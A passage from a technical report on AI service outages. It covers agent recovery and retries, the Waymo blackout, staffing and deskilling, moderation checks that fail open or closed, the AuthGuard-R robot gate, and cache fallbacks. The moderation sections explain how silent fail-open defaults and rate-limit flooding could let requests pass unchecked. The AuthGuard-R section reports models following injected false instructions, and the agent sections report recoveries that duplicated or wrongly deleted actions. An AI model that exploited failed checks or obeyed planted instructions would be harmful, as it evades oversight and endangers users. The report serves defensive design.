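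*Agentic AI-RAN* (He, Luo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for mobile phone networks, in which a language model sets policies over minutes while simpler programs closer to the radio equipment make the decisions due within a second.

Kopetz's watchdog, which stops a machine when a regular signal fails to arrive, is a minimal local fallback. The Wuhan incident suggests that a vehicle in traffic needs much more on board, including enough perception and planning to find and reach the roadside. The local controller also needs its own sensors and power, or the fault that cuts the connection could disable it too.

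### Tasks left half finished

An AI agent may make hundreds of calls to complete one job. If it makes 200, and each has an independent 99.5% chance of success, the chance that none fails is 0.995^200, or 37%. For 99% of such jobs to run without a failure, each call would have to succeed 99.995% of the time.

If the agent retries each failed call once, and the retries fail independently of the first calls, 99.5% of the jobs finish. In practice failures come in clusters. More than 37% of jobs would then meet no failure, but an agent's retries during an outage will probably fail too, and the agent will stop partway through its job. This is harmless if it was only reading documents, but if it had cancelled a clinic's appointments and not yet booked the new ones, patients could be left without appointments.

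A checkpoint is a saved record of progress from which the agent can resume. An agent that restarts from the beginning after every failure needs 345 calls on average to finish the 200-call job. With a checkpoint after every 20 calls, it needs about 211. *AgentRewind* (2026) describes a system that records the agent's instructions, the model's inputs and outputs, each use of a tool, and the resulting changes to the files or other data under its control. To return to an earlier point, the system restores both the data and the agent's memory of what it had done. It reuses the model's earlier answers from the log instead of calling the model again.

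The newest checkpoint is not always the right one to restore after a failure. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. If a later tool call fails, starting over would discard the approved work, and restoring the latest checkpoint would bring back the faulty edit. The agent should instead return to the approved version, provided the approval still applies.

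Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo anything outside the system's control. An agent restored to a point before it sent a payment may have no record of the payment and send another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of five agent frameworks that demonstrated a double payment of this kind and unauthorized forwarding of email.

If an agent orders medicine and gets no reply, the pharmacy may never have received the order, or it may have accepted the order and only the confirmation was lost. In the second case, a retry could duplicate the order. The best protection is to make actions idempotent, which means that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. Setting an infusion pump to 5 millilitres an hour is idempotent, but raising its rate by 1 millilitre an hour is not, because repeating the command raises the rate again. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon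 LLM Agents*, a retry is safe if there is evidence that the action did not happen, the action is idempotent, or the receiving service discards duplicates. Otherwise the agent should check whether the pharmacy has a record of the order before placing it again.

Services often use an identifier attached to each operation to discard duplicates. If the same identifier arrives twice, the service returns the first result without repeating the operation. In *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong*, Trofimov and Novikov (2026) tested whether this works when the AI model chooses the identifier. They used recorded runs from AppWorld, a test environment in which agents write code to operate shopping, email and payment apps. In some runs, a block of code failed after part of it had taken effect, and the agent rewrote the code and tried again.

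Trofimov and Novikov examined a sample of 200 such episodes and confirmed from the database that 145 had been left half done. They could judge the outcome of 143 of these, and in 30 the agent's recovery did harm that remained at the end of the run. After adjusting for how they drew the sample, they estimated that 24.6% of recoveries did harm (95% interval 15.6% to 34.4%).

| Harm | Recoveries | Example |
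|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action | 20 | Creating the same address again |
| Deleted something | 4 | Emptying a shopping cart that the user had already filled |
| Made a new mistake | 6 | Ordering a product that nobody had asked for |

Identifiers did not noticeably help. In a pilot with 17 episodes and one small model, six recoveries were harmful without identifiers, five when the software enforced them, and seven when it also blocked every attempt to bypass them. The model usually gave the repeated action a new identifier, so the service could not recognize it as a repeat. Trofimov and Novikov then considered having the software derive the identifier from the content of each call. This would have caught every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 recoveries, but it would also have matched legitimate actions, such as putting a product back in a cart after emptying it, in 30 episodes.

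The 24.6% figure does not apply directly to outages, because the failures in this study were errors in the agents' own code and most of the harmful recoveries involved older or small models. When a hosted model goes down, the software that runs the agent usually keeps working and can record which actions have finished, so repeated actions should be rarer. But an agent that resumes after a three-hour outage, unlike one that retries within seconds, may find that a person has already done part of the work.

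Developers can also order an agent's steps so that stopping midway does little harm. The agent at the clinic could book each new appointment before cancelling the old one. An outage would then leave some patients with two appointments, which wastes a doctor's time, instead of none. The agent could also prepare all the changes first, then apply them together without calling the model again.

### The San Francisco blackout

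A fire at an electrical substation on 20 December 2025 cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. The blackout led to the best-documented case of automated systems handing back more work than people could handle. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer.

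The remote help came from people rather than a hosted model, but the case is still relevant because a car waiting for a remote response blocks the road whether a person or a model is supposed to answer.

The timeline combines the accounts that the company (Waymo, 2026) and the city (*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency*, 2026) gave to California's utilities regulator.

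| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first traffic lights go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stalled Waymo on the way |
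| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers ask Waymo to move a car that is blocking a fire crew |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6–8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stalled cars |

Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Some stops had other causes, such as congestion or other drivers' behaviour. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both describe the stops as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as Waymo had there.

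The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city does not describe what happened to the patient in its filing, and it cautions that the effects of stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Stalled Waymos also blocked public transport in seven reported incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes.

The cars also took up emergency dispatchers' time. San Francisco's 911 dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than usual, and most had nothing to do with Waymo. Between 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher waited for 53 minutes. There had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers called the hotline five times during another emergency without getting an effective response.

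In Fortune's report, Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in self-driving safety, called the events an "operational management failure". He thought that the company could not help so many cars at once, and that the cars' software had probably not failed. He said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the problems began, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. In Axios's *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety agency, said power cuts are too common in California to count as an unusual case.

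An earlier suspension would probably have helped, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the decision to suspend service. But it would not have cleared the streets immediately. The city's reports peaked after Waymo had stopped taking riders, perhaps because cars on their way to a depot still had to cross dark intersections and could still send requests for help.

Poor management of the queue may have made things worse. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, speculated that sorting and assigning requests badly can cause delays far longer than a company's shortage of staff would explain. He also noticed robotaxis blocking each other. A helper who answers requests in order of arrival may then advise a car that cannot move until another one does. Smith argues that a car should not count as highly automated under the industry's usual classification if it simply pauses in a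 traffic lane when a human driver would not.

Waymo now marks areas that have lost power, so its cars have more information and send confirmation requests less often. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologized and said the company could now bring in more staff during major incidents, but they did not say how many. According to SFCTA's summary, Waymo had also introduced a system for prioritizing operational problems and given its hotline staff more training.

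Reducing the number of requests is the most promising of these changes, because no realistic number of helpers could answer every car at once. Waymo said it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller outages. However, the fix depends on recognizing a blackout, and thick smoke or an earthquake could make hundreds of cars request help with a different problem at the same moment.

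### Staffing for an outage

Waymo had about 70 remote helpers on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. That is enough if cars need help rarely and at different times. Companies that use hosted models to reduce their staff similarly assume that few tasks will need a person at once, but an outage sends all the work back to the remaining staff at the same time.

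Suppose a medical advice service receives 300 messages an hour. A hosted model answers 240 of them and passes the other 60 to nurses. Each nurse can answer ten an hour, so the service employs seven per shift, which leaves a little spare capacity. Then the model goes down for three hours, about the average for the Anthropic disruptions that Wu counted.

| | Model working | Model down |
|---|---|---|
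| Messages for the nurses, per hour | 60 | 300 |
| Messages they can answer, per hour | 70 | 70 |
| Growth of the backlog, per hour | 0 | 230 |

After three hours, 690 people are waiting. If the nurses answer in order of arrival, someone who wrote just before the model came back will wait almost ten hours. If the nurses clear the backlog using only their spare capacity of ten messages an hour, they will need 69 hours. The real queue could be shorter if people gave up, or longer if they wrote again to ask what was happening.

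The service would need 30 nurses on every shift to answer everyone during an outage, which would remove most of the savings from using the model. But it may not need to answer everyone right away. If 5% of the messages are urgent, two nurses can handle the 15 an hour that need a quick reply. Finding those 15 is difficult, especially if the model normally sorts the messages. A short form with fixed questions, such as whether the person has chest pain, could identify them without a model. The service could then tell everyone else that their reply will be delayed and where to go if they get worse.

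Staffing only for urgent work is therefore affordable in this example, as long as the sorting still works. It would not be affordable for a service where nearly every request is urgent, such as a crisis chat. That service needs either enough people to replace the model or an agreement with another staffed line that can take its users.

### Whether people keep the skill

The example also assumes that the nurses are as good without the model as they were before it arrived. Evidence from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel for growths that could become cancer, gives reason to doubt this. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared examinations done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that points out such growths. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one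 precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

By contrast, customer support workers who had used an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace even when it went down, according to Wu's summary of a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025). The assistant suggested replies to customers, and the workers' pace during outages suggests that they had learned from it.

Both findings could be right, because the two tools help in different ways. A suggested reply shows a worker how to solve a problem, and the worker can remember the solution. A box around a growth shows the doctor where to look in this patient but may teach little about how to search the next one. Doctors who expect the box might also search less carefully. The studies also measured different things. The colonoscopy study measured what the doctors found. The support workers kept their speed, but that does not show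 whether their answers were equally good.

The colonoscopy result is directly relevant to safety, but it is weaker evidence of causation because the study was observational. Differences between the patients or a heavier workload could explain some of the drop. The support study is more relevant to outages because it used real ones, although a slow reply about software is rarely dangerous.

Neither result covers people who have never done the job without AI. A nurse with 20 years of experience may lose some skill, but a new nurse who has always started from the model's draft might never have learned to write the advice alone. Hospitals could test this by having staff work without the tool for one shift a month. This would reduce productivity somewhat, but it would keep staff in practice and show how many of them the hospital needs during an outage.

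### Documented injuries

There seem to be no publicly documented cases of a hosted model's outage injuring someone or making a clinic or crisis service fail a patient. Several major chatbots went down on 3 September 2026. The OECD's *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026) classed the harm as economic, and its AI-generated summary mentions no reports of physical harm.

Wicklund (2026) reported that ECRI, an American patient-safety organization, included "digital darkness" in its top ten health technology hazards for 2026. The term covers any sudden loss of electronic systems and patient records, so its inclusion is not evidence about hosted models in particular.

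The closest documented harms are the delayed ambulance in San Francisco and the collisions in Wuhan. A shortage of human helpers caused the delay, and a failure that Baidu has not explained caused the collisions. These incidents make it plausible that a hosted-model outage could hurt someone in the same way, but they don't establish how often it would.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, as it was with the operators' postmortems. If a nurse's advice arrives two hours late, the patient's record may show the delay but not that a model was down. Hospitals could look for such cases by comparing the times of their incident reports with those of the provider's outages, much as Wu did with trading programs.

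## When the safety check is itself a remote call

Many products use a second model to check messages for abuse, private data or dangerous instructions before passing them on. This moderation model often runs on a remote server too, so it can fail while the main model still works. The product must then either let the message through (fail open) or block it (fail closed).

### A check that times out

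A product can check the user's prompt, the model's answer, or an action that an agent proposes, such as sending an email. For each check, the product or a gateway acting for it sends the text to a moderation model, waits for a verdict, and then passes the text on, rewrites it or blocks it.

Microsoft builds a safety check into Azure OpenAI, its service for running OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, classifiers (models that sort text into categories) rate prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a prompt's rating is too high, the customer gets an HTTP 400 error. If an answer's rating is too high, the service normally withholds the answer and gives "content_filter" as the reason.

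If the check on an answer times out, the customer gets the answer anyway:

1. The main model finishes its answer, but the classifiers do not rate it in time.
2. The service returns the answer unfiltered, with the usual success code.
3. A field in the response contains the error "content_filter_error" and a note that the contents are not filtered.
4. The product shows the answer to the user, unless its developers wrote code to look for that error.

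Microsoft advises developers to look for it. An October 2024 version of its *Content filtering* page describes the same behaviour, and the wording had barely changed by April 2026.

A product that only looks for errors will miss a safety check that fails without producing one. A stricter product could show an answer only if the response includes proof that the check ran. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes an option that makes this possible by adding each category's severity rating to the response.

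### How long checks take

Even a working check adds delay. If the product checks the prompt, calls the model and then checks the answer, the total time is

T = t_in + t_model + t_out

where the three terms are the times for the prompt check, the model and the answer check. If the prompt check runs in parallel with the model, the total falls to

T = max(t_in, t_model) + t_out

If each check takes 0.3 seconds and the model takes two seconds, the user waits 2.6 seconds in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

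TrueFoundry's *AI Gateway Guardrails Overview*, documentation for a gateway between products and models, explains which checks can run in parallel with the model. A check that only accepts or rejects a prompt can run in parallel, because the gateway cancels the model's work if the prompt fails. A check that removes a card number has to finish before the prompt reaches the model. Checks on an agent's actions also have to finish before each action, since cancelling a request does not restore a deleted file. An agent that takes 200 actions, each with a 0.3-second check, therefore waits an extra minute.

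A check that has stopped responding causes a much longer delay. LiteLLM, the routing program whose counting bug locked out users, can send requests to many companies' moderation services. LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS* gives a default timeout of ten seconds for a service from the security company Palo Alto Networks. For Cygnal, a service from Gray Swan, the default in LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal 防護欄* is 30 seconds. If Cygnal stopped responding, an agent with 20 checked calls could spend ten minutes waiting, even though LiteLLM would eventually let every call through. A circuit breaker would prevent most of this delay. A robot that needs an answer within a second could not wait for either timeout, so the checks on its movements should run on board.

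Attempts to reduce delay can also disable a safety check. TrueFoundry's gateway does not check streamed answers, because its answer checks need the complete text. Microsoft's engineers introduced streaming partly to prevent timeouts. A developer who did the same on TrueFoundry's gateway would lose the answer checks even without an outage. Azure OpenAI's filter does work on streamed answers.

### Documented defaults

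Companies disagree about what should happen when a check fails. The table draws on documentation from Microsoft, Google Cloud (*Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*), OpenAI (the *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library), Anthropic, and LiteLLM (including *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* and *Bedrock Guardrails*).

| Software | Check | Default if the check fails |
|---|---|---|
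| Azure OpenAI | Built-in content filter | Continues, with an error field |
| Google's Agent Platform | Model Armor | Continues unscreened |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library | Any check the developer adds | Continues, and reports no violation |
| LiteLLM | Gray Swan Cygnal | Continues, and logs the failure |
| LiteLLM | Palo Alto Prisma AIRS | Blocks |
| LiteLLM | Google Model Armor | Blocks |
| LiteLLM | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Blocks |
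| Claude Code | Review of an agent's actions | Blocks |

Google's platform and LiteLLM respond in opposite ways when Model Armor, Google's moderation service, fails. Google's platform skips the check if the service is unreachable, has an internal error or is not available in the region. LiteLLM blocks the request if the service has a network, quota or template error. A company that moved from one platform to the other could therefore reverse how it handles failed safety checks without changing its moderation service.

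The two companies probably have different priorities. If a model provider failed closed, a fault in its filter would cause an outage for every customer. Someone who connects a separate security product to LiteLLM wants the check, and may accept some lost requests to keep it.

OpenAI calls its default "Fail-Safe Mode", a name that could mislead an engineer because the mode puts continued operation first. If a check cannot run in this mode, it returns the same "no violation" signal as a check that passes. OpenAI's example of such a failure is an invalid model name, so a typo could disable a check indefinitely while everything appeared to work. The stricter option, "Fail-Secure Mode", raises an error instead.

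In Google's integration, too, a successful answer with no block signal does not prove that Model Armor ran, according to *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* by Promptfoo, a company that makes testing tools. Promptfoo recommends logging skipped checks separately from clean results.

Some products have different defaults for different failures. Fiddler, which sells another moderation service, documents separate settings for two of them. By default, a request is blocked if LiteLLM cannot reach the service but allowed if a check inside the service times out. A complete outage would therefore stop requests, while a slowdown could let them through unchecked. Someone who tested only by disconnecting the service would wrongly conclude that it always fails closed.

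TrueFoundry offers three policies. "Enforce" blocks both violations and requests whose check returns an error, "Enforce But Ignore On Error" blocks only violations, and "Audit" logs without blocking anything. TrueFoundry suggests starting with Audit, then moving to the middle policy, and using Enforce where a company needs strict compliance. Its built-in content moderation uses OpenAI's moderation service, so an outage at OpenAI could disable the check even for a customer whose main model comes from another provider.

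### Deciding whether to block

Suppose a model and its safety check are each available 99.5% of the time and fail independently. If the product fails closed, it needs both, so its availability falls to 99.0% and its downtime doubles from 3.6 to 7.2 hours a month. If it fails open, it is available whenever the model is, but about 5,000 of every million requests go unchecked.

Let q be the share of requests that the check would rightly stop, H the average harm from each of those, and C the cost of refusing a request. Letting an unchecked request through then does qH of harm on average, so the product should block when

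qH > C

If q is 0.001 and C is $0.50, five of the 5,000 unchecked requests are harmful, and blocking all 5,000 would cost $2,500. Blocking is worthwhile if each harmful request would do more than $500 of damage. The formula overstates this threshold by 50 cents because it includes a cost for refusing the five harmful requests.

The threshold, C / q, is sensitive to both numbers. The values below are illustrative.

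| Situation | q | C | Block if H is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.001 | $0.50 | $500 |
| People exploit the outage | 0.01 | $0.50 | $50 |
| A local filter catches 60% of harmful requests | 0.0004 | $0.50 | $1,250 |
| A few users need urgent help | 0.001 | $50.50 | $50,500 |

A company can estimate q by running the check in a mode like TrueFoundry's Audit and having people review a sample of the flagged requests. It should count only requests that the main model would have answered harmfully, since many models refuse some dangerous requests themselves. C is usually visible as lost sales and complaints. H is harder to estimate, particularly for rare disasters, and it often falls on someone other than the company, so a company that counts only its own losses will tend to fail open too readily.

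### Why an outage changes the numbers

An estimate of q from ordinary traffic may be too low during an outage, because people who want to misuse a product have more reason to try when its check is down. Suppose a service normally receives 100,000 requests an hour, of which 100 are harmful. If word of the outage spreads and people send another 900 harmful requests, q rises almost tenfold and the threshold falls to about $50.

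Attackers may be able to cause the failure. NeuralTrust documents a fail-open setting for its moderation service that applies to every unsuccessful response, including the 429 error for too many requests. If a customer turns it on, someone who sends enough traffic to exceed the check's rate limit can get the next messages through unchecked. The setting also covers the 401 error for invalid credentials, so an expired key could leave the product unprotected until somebody noticed the warnings.

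Google's platform still reports quota errors when a customer has set Model Armor to block violations, which makes flooding less useful to an attacker. LiteLLM by default blocks files larger than 4 MB, which Model Armor cannot scan, so an attacker cannot avoid the check by hiding instructions in an oversized file. Both attacks are plausible, but none of these companies describes a real case in its documentation.

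Refusing a request can also be dangerous. Suppose one message in 200 to a health chat comes from someone who urgently needs help, and leaving that message unanswered does $10,000 of harm on average. This adds $50 to the average cost of a refusal, which raises the threshold for failing closed from $500 to $50,500. Failing closed would then be the wrong choice for most kinds of harmful message, even though it looks more cautious.

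A check can block urgent messages even when it works. On Microsoft Q&A (2025), a support forum, a developer asked about an agent meant to detect signs of self-harm and call a tool in response. The reply explained that Azure's filters could block or cut short such conversations, and that customers could not turn the filters off completely. A filter that treats every mention of self-harm as a violation may block the messages the agent was built to detect.

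But in a crisis chat, an unchecked answer could also do serious harm, such as by encouraging someone to hurt themselves. The charity that runs the chat can reduce the harm from blocking unchecked answers by showing the number of a staffed line whenever it withholds one. The text is fixed, so showing it requires neither the model nor the check.

### Designs between open and closed

During an outage, a small local filter can replace part of the missing check, so a product does not have to treat every request alike. TrueFoundry lists filters that match patterns, such as card numbers, and others that detect risky database commands, such as deleting a whole table. Filters like these use fixed rules, so a developer can run them on the product's own computers without a hosted model.

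If a local filter caught 60% of what the remote check would stop, q among the remaining requests would fall from 0.001 to about 0.0004, and keeping the product running would make sense for harms of up to $1,250. But people can easily evade fixed rules by rephrasing a request, so the filter would probably catch a smaller share of deliberate attacks. It is better at catching narrow dangers with a recognizable form than at judging whether advice is harmful.

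Another option is to let an agent read but not change anything. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. A fixed set of tools that cannot modify anything, including file reads and text searches, runs without the classifier. Most edits to files in the user's working folder also skip it. Riskier actions, such as most commands and network operations, need the classifier's approval, and Claude Code refuses them if the classifier doesn't respond.

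While the classifier is down, the agent could therefore still investigate a bug but not publish a fix. It can stop work after ten consecutive responses without a verdict, and the user can switch to manual mode and approve actions personally. An agent at a clinic could work the same way, looking up appointments but not cancelling them. Reading is safe only if sending stays blocked, because otherwise the agent could leak patients' records.

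Delayed review lets a message through and checks it later. It works when someone can undo the harm, as with a forum post that moderators can remove an hour later, but not for a payment or a dose of medicine. The product must also record which messages it did not check. In December 2025, LiteLLM's *PANW Prisma AIRS guardrail enhancements* introduced a choice between blocking and allowing requests when the Prisma AIRS service fails, with blocking as the default. It also added a header that can mark traffic as unscanned, which would let a developer find and check those messages later.

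Anthropic uses a related method for subagents, which are helpers that Claude Code starts for part of a job. The classifier normally reviews a subagent's work before the main agent reads its report. If the classifier is unavailable, the report arrives with a note to verify the work before acting on it. This is more permissive than Anthropic's rule for actions, but a report does nothing until the main agent acts on it, and risky actions still need a verdict from the classifier. The main agent may still ignore the note, which is the remaining danger.

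### AuthGuard-R

Robots need finer distinctions, because blocking all movement can be as dangerous as allowing it. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) proposes a design that separates a robot's ordinary actions from a few emergency ones. A language model plans the robot's work but cannot decide what the robot may do. A human operator approves and digitally signs a mission that names the robot, the objects it may handle, the places it may enter and the time limit. An authorization gate compares each planned action with the mission, and a separate gate checks whether the action is physically safe. The robot acts only if both gates accept the action.

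The authorization gate applies fixed rules without calling a model, so an outage at a model provider would not disable it. It can still fail if its program crashes or it loses data it needs. Chepuri and Srivastava make it fail closed for ordinary actions, so a hospital robot whose gate cannot confirm a medicine package's destination would stop the delivery and could ask for clarification.

People approve a separate policy in advance for emergency actions, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a human for help. This separation fits the decision rule because a delivery can often wait, but refusing a command to stop could injure someone.

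If the gate crashes, the controller must never carry out the model's raw plan. Chepuri and Srivastava therefore want every ordinary command to pass through the gate before it reaches the motors. Emergency commands would need a separate route, or the same crash would block them too.

In tests, Chepuri and Srivastava gave two language models false instructions, such as a printed note with a new destination. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed them in 23 of 120 trials, and Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, in 86 of 120. The gate rejected all 109 resulting actions and, in a separate test, accepted all seven legitimate ones. Without the gate, nearly four times as many of the rejected actions would have gone through with Qwen as with Haiku, so q depends heavily on the main model.

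These experiments tested attacks on the models, not crashes of the gate, so the failure policy remains a proposal. They also used a symbolic model of a robot's actions, not a physical robot or a full simulator.

Emergency actions need strict conditions. In an early run, the gate wrongly accepted an order to return to base because the mission did not require the battery to be low. After Chepuri and Srivastava added that condition, the gate rejected the same order. Without such conditions, an attacker could use false warnings to send a robot home or keep it from working. Stopping needs conditions too, since a robot halfway across a road should usually finish crossing.

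## Stored answers, smaller models and silent degradation

A product that loses access to its hosted model can often fall back on another way of answering. It usually does so when a call fails or times out, or when a circuit breaker opens.

| Fallback | What the user gets | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exact-match cache | The stored answer to an identical question | The facts or the person asking may be different |
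| Semantic cache | The stored answer to a similar question | One decisive detail may differ |
| Smaller or local model | A new answer from a weaker model | It looks like the usual answer |
| Fixed rules | A scripted reply or a keyword search | The rules miss cases that nobody foresaw |
| Reduced features | The product without some AI functions | A missing warning looks like an absence of danger |
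| Queue | A reply once the model is back | The user may think someone is already acting |

tianpan.co's *The Model API Is Tier 0 Now* advises developers to choose a fallback for each feature separately, and to do so before an outage. The choice matters for safety because an error message prompts people to look for help elsewhere, while a fluent wrong answer does not.

### Stored answers to the same question

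A cache stores a model's earlier answers. An exact-match cache returns a stored answer only if the new request is identical to an earlier one. Products often check the cache before every call to the model because a stored answer is cheaper and faster. Mistakes from cached answers therefore also occur when the model is available, and an outage mainly adds pressure to rely on the cache more.

Before reusing a cached answer, the software has to compare everything the model used, including the user's records, the developer's instructions and any documents the model looked up, because the same question can need different answers. Two patients may both type "Can I take amoxicillin?" when only one has a penicillin allergy in their medical record. Few personal questions will match in every respect, so the cache will be little help with them in an outage.

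An exact match also repeats old mistakes. Shah (2026), in *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested caches with a small open model that looked up documents before answering. In one test that repeated earlier questions word for word, a simple cache gave wrong answers to 15.5% of queries. Presumably, the model had made most of these errors the first time.

### Expiry times

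Stored answers go out of date, so developers give them an expiry time, after which the software discards them. If a fact changes at random moments, once every D days on average, the chance that an answer of age t days is out of date is

1 − e^(−t/D)

If a price list changes about once every 30 days, the chance that a stored answer is out of date is 3% after one day, 21% after a week and 63% after 30 days. A pharmacy's stock changes much faster and might need an expiry time of minutes. No expiry time works well for a sudden drug recall, so the software should also delete a stored answer as soon as its source changes.

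Shah measured what happens without that step by changing numbers in the source documents and asking the same questions again. A simple semantic cache gave wrong answers to 35% of queries in one test and 51.5% in another. Shah then added four checks: the questions had to be similar, the search had to find mostly the same documents, their versions had to match, and most of the answer's important words had to appear in the current text. Wrong answers fell to 0% and 1.5%, almost entirely because of the last check.

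The improved cache was safe largely because it hardly ever answered, serving only 0.5% and 2% of queries in those two tests and sending the rest to the model. During an outage the model is unavailable, so nearly all users would get no answer. That is still better than a wrong answer about a dose, but a cache with a low error rate in a study may be almost useless as a fallback.

A long outage also empties the cache. If answers expire after 24 hours and their ages are evenly spread, 54% of them will have expired 13 hours into the outage. A developer could extend the expiry time for harmless facts such as a clinic's address, and show the date of each answer.

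### Stored answers to similar questions

People rarely phrase a question the same way twice. A semantic cache compares meanings by using an embedding model, which turns each question into a list of numbers, or vector. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors a and b is

cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If the similarity reaches a set threshold, the cache returns the stored answer. Baral, Ralev and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Operational Gap in Semantic Caching*, give the example of "how do I reset my password?" and "forgot login credentials", which can share an answer. They cite studies in which about a third of web searches and chatbot queries repeated or resembled earlier ones, so the savings can be large.

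Similar questions can need different answers. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, point out that a question about pausing a subscription and one about cancelling it have similar embeddings.

Suppose a clinic's chat uses a semantic cache with a threshold of 0.95. In the morning a patient writes, "I have no penicillin allergy. Can I take amoxicillin for a tooth infection?" The model replies that amoxicillin is a common choice if a dentist prescribes it, and the cache stores the reply. In the afternoon the provider goes down, and a second patient writes, "I have a penicillin allergy. Can I take amoxicillin for a tooth infection?" Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the second patient should not take it.

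*Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared "History of diabetes" with "No history of diabetes" using three embedding models. The models gave the pair similarity scores of 0.82, 0.56 and 0.97, the highest from the model trained on medical text. If the two amoxicillin questions also scored 0.97, the second patient would get the first patient's answer, quickly and with a success code.

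Doses carry the same risk, since "5 mg" and "50 mg" differ by one character. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025), a study of how search systems handle negation, uses a question about epinephrine and peanut allergy to show how misreading "not" could lead someone to misuse an emergency drug.

A stricter threshold of 0.98 would separate the two patients in this example, but it would also reject many harmless rephrasings. A better protection is to extract allergies, doses, ages and similar details from both questions and require them to match exactly. Xin and Abouelseoud tried a simpler rule, reusing answers only when the main verbs matched, but it cannot distinguish "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio".

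### How often semantic caches are wrong

Xin and Abouelseoud replayed about 210,000 requests from two public datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of web searches. The percentages in the table are shares of all requests.

| Threshold | Chat: answered from cache | Chat: wrong answer | Search: answered from cache | Search: wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 85.6% | 34.3% |
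| 0.97 | 72.8% | 5.2% | 28.1% | 4.7% |
| 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 10.9% | 1.4% |

These figures overstate the error rates, because the datasets count an answer as wrong whenever the two questions have different labels, even if the answer fits both questions. Xin and Abouelseoud had one person check 99 pairs with similarities of at least 0.97. From this they estimated that 82% of the supposed errors in the chat data and 88% in the search data were usable answers. The true rates at a threshold of 0.97 may be nearer 0.9% and 0.6%. In a separate sample of less similar pairs, far more of the errors were real, so the loose threshold remains dangerous.

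An average over ordinary traffic is also a poor guide to performance on the questions where a mistake matters most. In *Beyond Query Similarity*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) built 3,225 test pairs around changes in safety-relevant facts, such as whether a user has permission or whether a tool has finished. GPTCache, a widely used open-source semantic cache, returned an unsafe answer in 21.2% of its matches at a threshold of 0.70 and 10.4% at 0.90. The test was deliberately hard, so these rates are not estimates for normal use.

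Their own system, SafeCache, lists the conditions under which a stored answer is safe and compares each one with the new request. It averages the mismatches, but the average alone would not catch the allergy. If an answer depended on ten conditions, and nine matched perfectly while the allergy condition had a similarity score of 0.97 with its opposite, the average mismatch would be only 0.003. SafeCache therefore also applies rules that check for direct contradictions. Removing those rules raised the unsafe share of its matches from 0.37% to 0.94%.

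SafeCache sends doubtful matches to a second model for checking. In one experiment, Pan and colleagues instead treated all doubtful matches as non-matches. The share of unsafe stored answers fell to zero on their test, but the share of requests that got a safe stored answer also fell, from 36% to 23%. A product could use this stricter setting during an outage, when the checking model may also be unavailable.

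A small checking model can also run locally. Xin and Abouelseoud estimated that theirs would add 9 to 19 milliseconds per request on average. Without extra training, it did worse than a simple threshold on the search data, but it did better on all three of their main datasets after training on examples from each. On several years of customer messages to Comcast, training made it worse, because the share of reusable matches had risen from 1.0% to 5.2% by the time of the test. A clinic whose patients start asking about a new illness could have the same problem.

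It is hard to choose an embedding or checking model from standard scores alone. Baral and colleagues found that models that rank matches well can still do badly at any fixed threshold. One of their own checking models scored 0.82 out of 1 on the usual ranking measure, but only 29% of the answers it approved were correct, averaged over every possible rate of cache use. A perfect model would have reached 81% on the same data. Several of the researchers work for Redis, which sells caching software, so this unflattering result for their own model is fairly credible.

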